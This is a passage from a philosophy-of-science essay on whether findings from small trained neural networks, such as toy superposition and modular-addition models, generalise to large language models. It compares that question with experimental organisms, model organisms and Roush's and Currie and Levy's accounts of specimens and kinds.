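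In three of the twelve populations, the mutation rate rose about a hundredfold after 10,000 generations. Most new mutations are harmful, so one might expect a well-adapted population in an unchanging environment to keep its mutation rate steady or even lower it. Mutator alleles, which are gene variants that interfere with DNA repair or proofreading, caused the increase. These bacteria are completely asexual and do not reshuffle their genes, so when a beneficial mutation arose in a cell that carried a mutator allele, the two spread together. Sniegowski and colleagues, who reported this in 1997, inferred that the same process might produce high mutation rates in disease-causing *E. coli* and *Salmonella* outside the laboratory.

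The other finding was that cell size increased in jumps. In one population the average size was stable for 300 generations, grew by over 25% in the next 100, stayed stable for another 300 and then rose sharply again. Lenski and colleagues attributed the jumps to rare beneficial mutations that each swept quickly through the population. Some fossils also show long periods of little change interrupted by short bursts, and the researchers suggested that such sweeps might explain some of these cases too. For this to happen, the population must have used up its existing variation in fitness, and beneficial mutations must be rare enough to occur as isolated events.

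The inference about mutation rates relies on shared biology, since the bacteria in the flasks belong to the same species as wild *E. coli* and are closely related to *Salmonella*. The inference about fossils relies on hardly any shared biology, because its target is whatever populations met the conditions and left fossils of this sort, and those could be shellfish as easily as microbes. Parke notes that it isn't clear how to measure the material correspondence in this case, because nobody has said what the target consists of. Both inferences start from the same bacteria and flasks, so whether shared material supports an inference cannot depend only on the object being studied.

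Parke doesn't judge which inference is sounder, and the researchers stated both cautiously. But Parke accepts that shared material can matter when people know little about the target. We don't yet have a good understanding of how a new combination of drugs will act in the human body, so it makes sense to trust a test on mice, or better on human volunteers, more than a computer simulation of the body. A plausible reason is that a mouse has a working liver even if nobody knows how to model one, while the simulation includes only what its programmers thought of.

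### What a network's material could be

Running on similar chips does not support inferences from small networks to large ones, because weather simulations run on similar chips too. If shared hardware were enough, a weather simulation would be as good a guide to a large language model as a TinyStories network is. In biology, shared carbon and hydrogen likewise do not support inferences from one organism to another.

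Hardware matters to some extent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the same algorithm can give different results on a different computer or with a different compiler, the software that turns code into machine instructions. In training, small rounding differences can grow until two runs end with different weights, much as they would with different seeds. But a finding that disappeared whenever this happened would be of little use for projecting to any other network, large or small.

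The gallium arsenide example suggests a way to look for a better basis for inference, which is to replace only one ingredient and see whether the result changes. The engineers' simulation would give the same results on a different semiconductor. But in small networks, replacing the ReLU, removing weight decay and making the features sparser each changed the results.

By this test, a network's material is its operations, its training rule and its data. This is an odd use of the word "material", but these ingredients cause the behaviour that researchers study, as Guala wanted material causes to do. Small and large networks often share the operations and some form of the training rule, but rarely the data.

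When two networks share an operation, they resemble each other in what they do, not merely in how people describe them. The machine computes a layer by carrying out the equation $h = \phi(Wx + b)$, apart from rounding, so at this level having the same form amounts to having the same causes. By contrast, the similarity between the fluid and the black hole is between two models, either of which could be wrong.

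A chip carries out the equations of a weather simulation just as faithfully. The atmosphere does not carry them out, which is why the simulation can be wrong about the weather. But suppose a programmer used a small weather simulation to find out whether a certain method of calculation makes weather simulations unstable. Object and target would then share their operations, as they do when someone projects from a small network to a large one. Guala's contrast is therefore best applied to pairs of object and target, as Winsberg also reads it, because the same program can be both a simulation of the weather and an experiment on programs of its type.

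### Running a network and simulating one

A program that simulates addition actually adds, whereas a program that simulates a storm does not produce rain. If a program reproduces every step of the modular-addition network, with the same activations and answers, it is that network running on another machine. For an exact copy, there is therefore no difference between experiment and simulation.

The contrast returns as soon as the imitation is approximate. Theorists often replace the separate steps of gradient descent with a smooth curve, known as gradient flow, in which the weights change continuously:

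$$\frac{dw}{dt} = -\nabla \mathcal{L}(w)$$

The toy network with one weight, which should turn an input of 2 into an output of 6, has the loss $(2w - 6)^2$. If $w$ starts at 1, the solution of the equation is

$$w(t) = 3 - 2e^{-8t}$$

One training step corresponds to a time equal to the learning rate. The table compares the weight in actual training with the weight on the curve.

| | Start | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 |
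|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training, learning rate 0.05 | 1 | 1.80 | 2.28 | 2.57 |
| Curve, learning rate 0.05 | 1 | 1.66 | 2.10 | 2.40 |
| Training, learning rate 0.25 | 1 | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| Curve, learning rate 0.25 | 1 | 2.73 | 2.96 | 3.00 |

The curve is roughly right at the lower learning rate. At the higher one, it approaches the correct weight of 3, while the network's weight jumps between 1 and 5 forever. The curve is a simulation in Guala's sense because it follows the network's pattern without going through the network's steps, and it is wrong wherever it disagrees with the network.

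A small network performs the same type of operations as a large model, but fewer of them, with different weights and usually on different data. It is therefore neither an exact nor an approximate copy of the large model. Running a network is equivalent to simulating it exactly, but this guarantees only the obvious point that findings about a network carry over to exact copies of it.

### Which versions help the third step

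If "same stuff" means the same hardware, the materiality thesis gives the third step no support. If it means the same operations and training rule, the thesis supports the step only for findings that depend on nothing else. For example, the calculation for two features and one hidden number holds for any network with those equations and data, whatever hardware it runs on. But such findings can be proved, and a proof makes the appeal to a common kind unnecessary.

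Most findings also depend on the data and the training settings. Small networks trained by the same rule on the same modular sums can learn different algorithms if their settings differ. A shared training rule can therefore hardly guarantee that a small network and a language model, which are trained on different tasks, use the same mechanism.

A more modest version of the thesis fits the third step better. It starts from Parke's remark, made about drugs, that when people know little about the target, an object that shares its causes is a better first guide than one that doesn't. Nobody fully understands what gradient descent does to millions of weights at once, but a small trained network, unlike a transformer compiled from a program, has been through it, just as a mouse has a liver. Researchers who want to know what training tends to produce therefore have a reason to prefer the trained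 network, even before they know how any large model works.

A small trained network's advantage over a compiled transformer extends only to the causes that shaped the small network. The modular-addition network is a sample of what gradient descent does to a transformer, but not of what language does, because it wasn't trained on language. A TinyStories network was trained on some language, so it can be a limited sample of that too. Even where a small trained network is a better guide than a compiled transformer, it may still be a poor one.

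Wendy Parker's criterion of relevant similarity can support much stronger projections by replacing the third step. Researchers can project the findings on superposition as Lenski's group projected theirs to fossils: wherever features are sparse and outnumber the dimensions, a network trained by gradient descent may well store them in overlapping directions. They can apply this to a large model without knowing everything about how it works, which eases the problem of the extrapolator's circle. But they need evidence that the model's features meet these conditions, and its being a neural network is not such evidence.

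## Kinds, specimens and typical members

The third step of the argument is about kinds, not material, so it could be sound even if the materiality thesis is false. In a 2018 defense of experiments, the philosopher Sherrilyn Roush agrees with Parke and Winsberg that shared material does not give experiments special strength, but argues that a shared kind can.

### Black-boxing

The minerals jadeite and nephrite are both called jade. Green jadeite looks more like green nephrite than like lavender jadeite, but measuring lavender jadeite is a better way to predict its density because the two stones are the same mineral. Roush uses this example to show that close similarity in known properties need not extend to unknown ones.

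Roush's main example comes from physics. Around 1909 Hans Geiger and Ernest Marsden fired alpha particles, which are helium atoms without their electrons, at thin gold foil, and some bounced almost straight back. Physicists knew the mass and charge of the particles, but not how positive charge was distributed inside an atom. The leading theory was that it was spread evenly. In 1911 Ernest Rutherford explained the rebounds by proposing that atoms have a nucleus.

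Suppose that a physicist with the same skill and knowledge as Geiger and Marsden, and unlimited computing power, had tried to find out by simulation how the particles scatter. The program would have needed an arrangement of positive charge as input. The physicist would have had to guess it, because Geiger and Marsden didn't know it either, and the answer would have depended on the guess. Geiger and Marsden didn't need to guess, because the gold atoms they used already had the right arrangement.

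This is black-boxing, which means assuming that the target behaves like the sample without modelling how either works. Guala, who introduced the idea, thought shared material justified it. Roush replies that gold atoms could all contain the same amount of positive charge and still arrange it differently. Physicists could rule this out because they had good reason to think gold is a natural kind, whose atoms share even properties nobody has discovered yet (isotopes aside).

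According to Roush, an experiment is better than an equally well-informed simulation under two conditions:

1. The answer depends on something unknown, which the experimenter doesn't need to know in order to interpret the result.
2. The sample and the target belong to a kind whose members share this unknown feature.

If nothing relevant is unknown, a simulation is just as good. Whether a kind meets the second condition depends on the question. Two people may respond differently to a drug, so researchers may have to project a trial's results only to a narrower group, such as men aged 40 to 55. But for some questions about poisons, "mammal" may be narrow enough to justify projecting from mice to people.

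The kind can be artificial. Independent testers drive on a few tyres of one model and publish ratings for the whole model, even if the composition of the rubber is a trade secret. This is reasonable because the factory makes every tyre of that model in the same way and keeps the differences small.

A small trained network easily meets the first condition. Nobody fully understands how gradient descent arrives at the network's weights, and Nanda and colleagues didn't need to know how to see that their network had learned to add.

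The second condition is harder to meet. Trained networks are manufactured, so the tyre is the closest comparison. Two networks trained from the same recipe with different seeds are like two tyres of the same model. But a small network and a large model come from different recipes, so projecting from one to the other is more like using a bicycle tyre to predict how a lorry tyre will perform. The bicycle tyre could correctly predict that the lorry tyre will grip badly on ice, but it would be a poor guide to the lorry's braking distance.

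Roush's argument also compares experiments only with simulations, so it gives researchers a reason to train a small network instead of simulating one, but no reason to prefer the small network to the large model. An experiment on the large model would automatically meet the second condition.

### Specimens

In *Why Experiments Matter*, Currie and Levy also deny that an experiment's strength comes from shared material, and they pay more attention to how the experimenter obtains the object. They define a theory-testing experiment as a controlled investigation of a specimen, meaning a typical member of the class the theory is about.

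Their example is Isaac Newton's experiment on sunlight from the 1660s. Newton let a thin beam through a hole in a window shutter and spread it into a spectrum with a prism. A second hole let part of the spectrum through to a second prism. When Newton turned the first prism, a different part of the spectrum reached the second one, and the light landed in a different place on the far wall. Newton concluded that sunlight is a mixture of rays that bend by different amounts.

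Newton had control over the light because he could isolate a beam, manipulate it and repeat the procedure. The beam was also a specimen of sunlight, because it had the same composition as sunlight in general, and composition was the focal property. Sunlight rarely passes through two holes and two prisms, but this didn't matter because the holes and prisms left its composition unchanged.

Newton couldn't check that all sunlight had the same composition as the beam. He relied on what Currie and Levy call an unbiased drawing procedure, a way of taking an object from the world that is unlikely to pick an unusual one or to change it in a way that matters. Random sampling is the clearest case. Newton's procedure was less formal. He had no reason to think the sunlight at his window was unusual, or that passing through the window changed its composition.

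For Currie and Levy, this procedure separates specimens from models. A computer model may also share properties with its target, but modellers think so because they trust the assumptions behind the model. The same object can be both a specimen and a model. Lenski's bacteria are specimens of *E. coli*, and they can also serve as a model of evolution on a much larger scale. Even a computer simulation is a specimen while its programmers are testing it, because they want to learn about the simulation itself.

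Small trained networks are excellent subjects for controlled experiments. Elhage and colleagues could change the sparsity of the features, keep everything else the same and train as many networks as they liked. Currie and Levy, following Samir Okasha, explain that to test whether all Fs are G, it is better to make something F and see whether it becomes G than to find something that is already both. Elhage and colleagues did this by making features sparse, but nobody can make the features of English sparser to see what happens to a language model.

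### Is control what matters?

In *Observations, Experiments, and Arguments for Epistemic Superiority in Scientific Methodology*, Boyd and Matthiessen deny that physical manipulation makes experiments generally better than observations. They count a method as better if it reliably discriminates between more hypotheses, and they argue that observers with enough background knowledge can often do this as well as experimenters. Astronomers can't switch a galaxy's activity on or off, so one team compared active galaxies with inactive ones of similar shape and brightness. Interfering can also spoil the evidence. Dian Fossey avoided disturbing gorillas because she wanted to learn how they behave when left alone.

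Boyd and Matthiessen prefer to judge methods by characteristics such as how clear the signal is, how well researchers understand the background noise and how finely the conditions vary. This seems to explain better what small networks offer, since researchers can also manipulate large models by changing their activations and observing the effect on the output. The superposition network stands out for its clear signal, because its makers already knew its features.

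But the objection is about control, and Boyd and Matthiessen explicitly set aside the inference from object to target, on which the third step of the argument depends. Perfect control over a small network produces excellent knowledge of that network, but no knowledge of a large model unless the small network is a specimen of a class that includes the large one.

### Built, not drawn

Researchers build small networks instead of drawing them from the world, but choosing seeds at random gives them a fair sample of the networks that a training recipe can produce. Suppose a researcher trains 100 networks this way and finds some property in every one. If only 97% of the networks from this recipe had the property, the chance of this result would be $0.97^{100}$, or about 5%, so the researcher can be fairly confident that at least 97% have it. Keeping only the best runs, as Elhage and colleagues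 did, biases the sample.

Training more networks with different seeds doesn't help researchers project their findings to large models, because a recipe for a small network produces a small network whatever the seed. Researchers also don't choose recipes at random. They often choose a task because they expect to understand the network that learns it.

Biologists have a similar problem. *Model systems in developmental biology* (1995) argues that choosing species by practical criteria has given the field a sample that is biased as well as small. The sample favours, for example, species whose embryos develop quickly and in a way that is hard to disturb. This bias affects how biologists think development works and which parts of it they consider important. Bolker (2014), in *Model species in evo-devo*, describes a balance between representation and accessibility, and adds that the power of a model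 species depends heavily on the context.

Choosing a specimen for convenience does no harm if the convenience is unrelated to the property being studied. Newton presumably used his own window because it was convenient, which didn't affect the composition of the light. But a developmental biologist who chooses species for their fast, predictable development is selecting on development itself. Interpretability researchers who choose networks that are easy to understand have the same problem if they want to know whether trained networks generally contain mechanisms that people can understand.

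Currie and Levy think that researchers can often investigate how atypical an object is. Biologists, for instance, compare laboratory mutants with "wild-type" strains, which are closer to animals in the wild. Researchers could similarly check small networks by analysing some that were not chosen for their clarity.

### The clock and the pizza

Networks that all learn the same modular sums should be a good case for projection, since they form a much narrower kind than "neural network". In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained transformers to add numbers modulo 59. One was a standard transformer. In another, they replaced the attention with a constant, so that it always gave both numbers equal weight. Both learned the task, but Zhong and colleagues concluded that the two networks used different algorithms.

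The standard transformer used the method that Nanda and colleagues had found, which Zhong and colleagues call the Clock. It places the numbers on a circle and adds their angles. This requires multiplication, which attention can perform. The other transformer used a method that Zhong and colleagues call the Pizza. It also places the numbers on a circle, but then takes the midpoint between them.

An ordinary clock face shows why the halfway point is useful. These pairs all add up to 4 on a loop of 12, where 0 is at the top and the circle has radius 1:

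| Pair | Direction of the halfway point | Distance from the centre |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 3 | Towards 2 | 0.87 |
| 0 and 4 | Towards 2 | 0.50 |
| 6 and 10 | Towards 8 | 0.50 |
| 5 and 11 | None | 0 |

The first three halfway points lie on the line from 2 to 8. The halfway points of pairs with a different sum lie on a different line, and the lines divide the circle like cuts through a pizza. The network can therefore compute the answer from the line. This fails for 5 and 11 because they are opposite each other, which puts their halfway point at the centre. The halfway point of 0 and 6 is also the centre, although their sum is 6, so the network can't distinguish the two pairs.

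The scores that the two methods give to a possible answer $c$ differ by one factor:

$$\text{Clock: } \cos(w_k(a+b-c))$$

$$\text{Pizza: } \left|\cos\!\left(\tfrac{w_k(a-b)}{2}\right)\right| \cos(w_k(a+b-c))$$

The extra factor is 1 when the two inputs are equal and falls to 0 when they are opposite on the circle. Zhong and colleagues looked for this pattern in the network with constant attention. When they left it with only one circle, the Pizza formula explained 99% of the variation in its scores, compared with 75% for the Clock formula. The network normally avoids the problem of opposite pairs by using several circles, since numbers opposite on one are usually not opposite on another. It got 33% of the sums right with one circle and 91% with three. The Clock network got every sum right with three.

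Zhong and colleagues then trained networks with attention of intermediate strength. Networks usually learned the Pizza algorithm when attention was weak and the Clock when it was strong, with a sharp boundary between the two. Wider networks needed stronger attention to learn the Clock, so near the boundary, making a network wider can be enough to change which algorithm it learns. This makes it harder to project from small networks to large ones, even when the task and type of architecture are the same.

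These results also leave out most of the networks, because the two famous algorithms come from the minority that the researchers selected for analysis. By a strict standard, only 34% of the one-layer transformers arranged the numbers in circles, compared with 10%, 12% and 6% of those with two, three and four layers. Others arranged the numbers along lines or more complicated curves, and Zhong and colleagues left these for future study. Many of the networks had weakened attention, so the figures may not apply to standard transformers.

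### One algorithm after all?

Two papers from 2025 argue that the Clock and the Pizza have more in common than this suggests. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* treats them as versions of one abstract algorithm, based on the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which lets people identify a number from its remainders. For example, 10 is the only number from 0 to 90 that leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7 and remainder 10 when divided by 13.

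This exact method doesn't work on a loop of 59, because 59 is prime and so can't be split into smaller factors. According to the paper, networks use an approximate version. Each frequency narrows the answer to numbers close together on its circle, and combining several frequencies singles out the right one. The Clock and the Pizza are then two ways of carrying out the same method, just as programmers can write the same search algorithm with different data structures.

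The researchers tested this on transformers and on simpler networks without attention, with one to four layers. In many of them, replacing neurons with fitted sine waves didn't reduce accuracy. Each doubling of the loop's length added about the same number of frequencies. The exception was single-layer networks that receive the numbers in a fixed code instead of learning how to represent them. These use every possible frequency, or 29 for a loop of 59. Adding a layer greatly reduces the number, for reasons the researchers don't know, so the simplest network isn't typical even of slightly deeper ones.

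In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) make the stronger claim that the Clock, as Zhong and colleagues described it, doesn't occur naturally. They grouped all the neurons that share a frequency and examined the shape that the neurons' inputs formed across every possible sum. In the networks that Zhong and colleagues had published, the Clock and the Pizza both formed a nearly flat disc. Hundreds of newly trained networks showed the same similarity.

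A network design that keeps the two input numbers separate formed a torus, the surface of a doughnut, instead of a disc. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues put both shapes in the same family because a torus can be mathematically flattened into the disc. They acknowledge that they studied only modular addition.

Whether these networks are typical of one another therefore depends on the focal property:

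| Focal property | Do the networks share it? |
|---|---|
| Which sums fail when one circle is left | No, the Clock and the Pizza differ |
| Shape formed in the first layer | Yes for the Clock and the Pizza, but not for the design that keeps its inputs separate |
| Growth in the number of frequencies | Yes, if they learn their own representation of the numbers |

Abstract descriptions are more likely to hold for other networks because they leave out the details on which networks differ. But a description can be too abstract to be useful. "It gets the sums right" is true of all these networks and doesn't explain how they work. The approximate remainder algorithm is more informative because it predicts how many frequencies a network will need, but an engineer couldn't use it to predict which sums a damaged network will get wrong.

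Differences between seeds can also be superficial. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) compares networks trained from different seeds, including versions of the small language model Pythia-70m. It argues that the networks learn the same features, but that the directions representing those features match only after a rotation. If so, researchers can project the features from one seed to another, but not the raw directions.

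Other differences are harder to dismiss. *Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes* (2026) reports that transformers can learn two ways to sort a list, only one of which works on longer lists. Describing the two algorithms more abstractly doesn't make them equivalent for anyone who needs to sort longer lists.

### One rhythm, many circuits

Members of a biological kind can also differ internally while behaving alike. In *Similar network activity from disparate circuit parameters*, Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004) modeled the circuit that produces the pyloric rhythm, a repeating pattern of nerve activity in the stomachs of crustaceans. They simulated more than 20 million versions of a three-cell model, varying the connection strengths and the properties of the cells. Widely different versions produced virtually indistinguishable rhythms. Prinz and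 colleagues suggested that individual animals might also differ considerably in these respects.

Nowotny and Rabinovich, in *Models Wagging the Dog*, questioned whether a database of simulations is adequate for deciding how real circuits are built. Their caution is reasonable, since a simulation can show that different settings could produce the same rhythm, but not that real animals have such different settings. More than one set of simulations supports the possibility, though. In *When can neuronal activity-dependent homeostatic plasticity maintain circuit-level properties?*, seven of the 15 parameters covered more than 94% of their allowed range across simulated circuits whose cells all fired in the same order.

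If real animals vary in this way, we can generalize the rhythm from one animal to another, but not the connection strengths, even within one species. Similarly, if a small network and a large model both add correctly, this is weak evidence that they add in the same way.

Researchers can respond by studying many versions of a circuit instead of one. *Rhythmic circuit function is more robust to changes in synaptic than intrinsic conductances*, a later study of the pyloric circuit, used 100 models with different parameters and similar output. It found that the rhythm withstands changes to the connections between cells better than changes to the cells' own electrical properties. A result that holds across such different circuits is a better candidate for projection than one from a single circuit, because it doesn't depend on one group of settings. For language models, *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head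 Stability* (2026) similarly warns against treating a circuit from a model trained on data about a disease as an explanation of the disease unless the circuit also appears with other seeds.

### Which kind, and which properties?

The kinds that small and large networks share support different projections:

| Kind | What it supports projecting | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network trained by gradient descent | Results that follow from the shared equations | Which algorithm a network learns |
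| Transformer | What attention is able to compute | Whether training will make use of it |
| Transformer trained on text | Some effects of patterns common to both sets of text | Effects of size, and of text that only one network saw |

Even the narrowest of these kinds may be too broad. In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) trained transformers on sequences from a fixed set of random processes. The number of processes in the set helped determine whether a transformer memorised them or learned a method that also worked for new ones. The type of data was the same throughout, so a kind would have to specify how varied the data are for a mechanism found in one member to be expected in the others. This matters for TinyStories networks because children's stories are much less varied than the text used to train a large language model.

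The third step is therefore too general. A finding about one member of a kind is good evidence about the others only if members of that kind tend to share the property, and researchers need a reason to think they do. Physicists had such a reason for gold, because chemists had long experience of the elements being uniform. Such experience also eases the problem of the extrapolator's circle, since people can learn that a kind is uniform in some respect without knowing how its members work. But to get it for neural networks, researchers have to compare small networks with large ones on some properties before they can generalize findings about other properties from small networks to large ones.

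## What Ankeny and Leonelli mean by a model organism

Biologists have spent decades finding out which discoveries about flies, worms and mice also hold in other species. According to an influential account by the philosophers Rachel Ankeny and Sabina Leonelli, the fruit fly's status as a model organism depends partly on its biology and partly on what researchers want to learn from it, how they have altered it, and what institutions they have built around it. If this is right, being a neural network is not enough for a small network to do for AI researchers what the fly does for biologists.

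### Why a pigeon is not a model organism

In *What's so special about model organisms?*, Ankeny and Leonelli (2011) object to calling every laboratory species a model organism. The term was still uncommon in scientific papers in the late 1980s, but by 2010 laboratory manuals on "emerging" model organisms included the bat, the yam and the wallaby. Some scientists felt they had to call their species a model organism to win grants.

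Ankeny and Leonelli call the wider class experimental organisms. It includes pigeons, dogs and turtles, which biologists choose because they suit a particular question. The developmental biologist Scott Gilbert studies red-eared terrapins because turtles convert soft tissue into bone as their shells form. He still uses them, although he calls them a "horrible system to use" for anyone who needs a steady supply of research material.

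Model organisms are a small subset of experimental organisms. The clearest cases are the fruit fly, the roundworm *C. elegans*, baker's yeast, the zebrafish and a small weed called thale cress (*Arabidopsis thaliana*). There is no sharp boundary between model organisms and other experimental organisms, and most model organisms started out as ordinary experimental ones. The zebrafish is unusual because the people who promoted it planned from early on to make it a model organism, after watching how research on the worm and thale cress had developed.

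### Scope and target

Ankeny and Leonelli's account relies mainly on two terms. Representational scope is the range of other organisms to which researchers project their results. Representational target is the set of phenomena they use the organism to study, such as breathing or cell division. So far, the "target" of a projection has meant the system that researchers want to learn about, but in Ankeny and Leonelli's vocabulary that system falls under the scope.

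In the late 1600s Marcello Malpighi studied the lungs of frogs, which are much simpler than those of mammals but have a comparable basic structure. His representational target was respiration, and his representational scope was mammals.

| Organism | Representational target | Representational scope |
|---|---|---|
| Frog, as Malpighi used it | Respiration | Mammals |
| Red-eared terrapin | Shell development | Turtles |
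| *C. elegans* | Genetics, development, physiology and more | Potentially all animals, including humans |

A model organism has both a wide scope and a wide target. Biologists have studied many phenomena in *C. elegans*, including programmed cell death, a regulated process in which some of an organism's cells die, usually to the organism's benefit. Sydney Brenner, Robert Horvitz, John Sulston and others identified key genes that control it in the worm. Biologists later found corresponding genes in humans, and found that the basic features of the process are similar in plants and animals. This projection was very successful, but biologists had to study the other species to show that the worm was a good guide to them.

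The wide target reflects an ambition to understand the whole organism, including how its genes, development and physiology fit together, and eventually its evolution and ecology too. Ankeny and Leonelli distinguish preparing an organism as a resource for everyone from using it in one experiment. This is their reply to the objection that any one laboratory works on only a small part of the worm, just as Gilbert works on a small part of the turtle. They concede that understanding the whole organism may be an ideal for many scientists, or even just rhetoric for funders. But a database that combines what hundreds of laboratories have learned about one species is hard to explain without some such aim.

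### Standard strains

Laboratory fruit flies differ somewhat from wild ones. Biologists breed or genetically alter a species to produce a standard strain that has the features they value and varies as little as possible from one generation to the next. They often call this strain the "wild type", a name that Ankeny and Leonelli find paradoxical.

Biologists standardise the surroundings as well, including food, light and temperature. Ankeny and Leonelli's 2020 book calls the result "placelessness". A worm in Cambridge and a worm in Tokyo live in nearly the same conditions, so researchers can combine results from both. The drawback is that they learn how organisms develop in a laboratory, without the soil, climate and other species that affect them elsewhere.

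Even so, the specimens are never identical. Much research on flies uses two strains, Canton-S and Oregon-R. The Columbia strain of thale cress, which biologists used for the plant's reference genome, has split into several variants that probably carry different mutations. Ankeny and Leonelli therefore treat a model organism as a family of very similar specimens.

### The repertoire

Ankeny and Leonelli use the word "repertoire" for the shared materials, methods, institutions and commitments that sustain research on an organism. Stock centres keep standard strains alive and send them to laboratories on request, and the worm has had one since 1978. Databases such as FlyBase and WormBase collect what researchers know about each species. Many research communities also expect members to share data and techniques before publication, a norm that thale cress researchers call "share and survive".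 Long-term government funding pays for much of this.

The parts depend on one another. Some fly stock centres closed in the 1990s for lack of money, which set the research back for a time. Fly researchers lobbied for help, two US funding agencies jointly supported one of the centres, and users began to pay fees.

Thale cress shows how much a repertoire can matter. Friedrich Laibach began collecting its natural variants systematically in the late 1930s, attracted by its short generations and fairly simple genetics. In the 1960s Gerhard Röbbelen started a newsletter about the plant, which he called the "botanical *Drosophila*". Most plant biologists were not persuaded. Funders wanted research on crops such as tobacco, and chemicals that produced mutations in other species had little effect on thale cress.

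In 1986 researchers found an easy way to produce mutants of thale cress, using a bacterium to carry new genes into the plant. The US National Science Foundation had decided to fund the work generously, and within five years Britain, Germany, Japan and the European Union were funding it too. By 2000 thale cress had become the first plant with a fully sequenced genome. Hardly anyone in 1960 would have accepted it as a guide to other plants, even though it was no less a plant then.

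The mouse may be the most widely used model organism in research on human disease, but by Ankeny and Leonelli's criteria it is a less typical model organism than the worm. Companies own or sell many of the strains, and mouse researchers share less data and do not form a single community. This suggests that the criteria describe a particular way of organising research, and the species that meet them may or may not be the best ones for learning about humans.

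### Good models, or merely accepted ones?

In their 2020 book, Ankeny and Leonelli also argue that plausibility makes a model organism a good one. Plausibility depends on whether a research community accepts the organism as a serious tool and whether the organism fits the community's existing questions, methods and data. An organism can be plausible before anyone has much evidence that results from it will hold elsewhere.

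In alcoholism research, for example, mice seem a poor choice because they are reluctant to drink alcohol when they can have water. Researchers agreed that an acceptable animal had to drink enough alcohol by mouth to affect its body, drink for that effect and not for the taste or calories, work to get more, and develop tolerance and dependence. These conditions helped make the mouse a plausible model. But a mouse can meet all of them even if the causes of its drinking are quite different from those of alcoholism in people.

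The biologist Jessica Bolker objects to this approach in a review of the book. Bolker argues that projection depends on how well a species' biology matches that of other species, "not just how well researchers believe it does so". Bolker also complains that Ankeny and Leonelli acknowledge how artificial standard strains are but don't discuss how this limits what biologists can infer from them. The omission matters most in medicine, because people vary widely and their environments affect them.

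Ankeny and Leonelli accept that the usual species are poor guides to how the environment influences development, and they warn of an "organism imperialism" in which researchers keep using a familiar species when another would suit the question better. But they don't give biologists a method for working out which results depend on the artificial conditions. Some medical researchers have found a practical one. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they re-expose laboratory mice to microbes, because very tightly controlled animals can be worse guides to patients.

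I think Bolker's main point is correct where projection is concerned.

Plausibility explains why researchers adopt an organism or a network, but GPT-2's popularity as a research subject does not make a finding about it any truer of larger models.

### Squid, tortoises and convenience

Biologists often justify their choice of species by citing the physiologist August Krogh, who wrote in 1929 that for a large number of problems there will be some animal on which they can be most conveniently studied. Krogh had worked on lungs with Christian Bohr, who used tortoises because their windpipe divides high in the neck, which makes it easier to study each lung separately. Clark, Hutchinson and Garland (2022) give the example of jumping. Frogs and kangaroos are good animals for studying it because they jump readily, whereas studying turtles is unlikely to reveal much about it.

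The best-known case is the squid *Loligo*, which has a very wide nerve fibre, or axon. The axon's width made it much easier to use the voltage clamp, a technique that holds the voltage across a cell's membrane steady while the experimenter measures the current.

In *‘Extreme’ organisms and the problem of generalization*, Green, Dietrich and colleagues (2018) discuss the criticism that Krogh's principle encourages unwarranted generalizations from convenient species. They use the term "Krogh organisms" for species that biologists choose because one trait is unusually accessible, not because the species resembles others. Such species tend to lack standard strains and lasting infrastructure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that they usually do not support generalizations the way model organisms can.

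Research on the squid shows that findings from one species sometimes hold in others. Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley used the squid's giant axon to work out how sodium and potassium ions crossing the membrane produce a nerve impulse, and human nerves use the same basic mechanism. The axon's width made the measurements possible, but the mechanism does not depend on it. Biologists still had to examine other nerves to learn how far the result extended. Krogh would probably have approved, since his famous advice follows a paragraph urging physiologists to study a wide range of species, as Clark and colleagues point out.

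### Choosing a standard network

For some years, interpretability researchers have been looking for a standard network to study, as biologists study the fruit fly. Conjecture's *Current themes in mechanistic interpretability research* (2022), a summary of discussions among researchers at several organisations, noted that the image classifier InceptionV1 had served as a model system in early work but that no transformer had yet done so. Sharkey and colleagues later wrote that a standard network should be open, inexpensive to study and representative of the systems that researchers care about. It should also have replicable training and exist in several versions trained from different seeds.

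Four candidates show how hard it is to get all of this at once. Two of them, the superposition network and the modular-addition network, have already been introduced. The third, GPT-2 small, is the smallest version of GPT-2 and has about 124 million parameters. The fourth, Pythia, is a family of language models that the non-profit EleutherAI released in 2023 specifically for research. Its main models range from 70 million to 12 billion parameters.

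| Criterion | Superposition network | Modular-addition network | GPT-2 small | Pythia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open | Yes | Yes | Weights, but not training data | Weights, data and code |
| Cheap | Very | Very | Yes | Yes, at the smaller sizes |
| Representative of large language models | Hardly | Hardly | Partly | Partly |
| Replicable training | Yes | Yes | Only approximately | Yes |
| Several seeds | As many as anyone wants | As many as anyone wants | One from OpenAI | Ten at each of five small sizes |

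The two toy networks do well on every criterion except representativeness, the one that projection depends on. Anyone can see whether a developer has published the training data, for example, but researchers can tell whether a network is representative only by comparing it with the large models it is supposed to represent, which brings back the extrapolator's circle.

Bolker points out that how easy it is to keep a species or read its genome depends on the available technology. The same is true of how easy it is to study a network. A network of 124 million parameters now runs on an ordinary laptop, and networks that are hard to study today may become easy enough to study that they can serve as standard ones.

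### The four networks by Ankeny and Leonelli's criteria

Ankeny and Leonelli's criteria separate the candidates more clearly.

The superposition network has a narrow representational target, because researchers use it almost only to study how features share dimensions. Its intended scope could be very wide, extending to any network with sparse features. It has no standard strain, and researchers train new networks each time, varying the number of features, their sparsity and their importance to suit the question. They don't need anything like a stock centre, because they can share a short recipe instead.

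The modular-addition network has a somewhat wider target, since researchers use it to study grokking, the algorithms that networks learn and the differences between seeds. But it isn't standardised either. The experiments described so far used loops of 59, 97 and 113 positions, and Zhong and colleagues also changed the attention. Researchers have come close to understanding one such network as a whole, but this is a much smaller achievement than understanding a whole worm, because the network does only one thing.

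A small genome is one of the advantages of model organisms, and the bacterium *Mycoplasma genitalium* has an extremely small one. But Ankeny and Leonelli argue that species like this have limited value for comparison because their structure is so simple and they lack most higher-level processes. An organism or network simple enough to understand completely may lack what researchers wanted to understand in its larger relatives.

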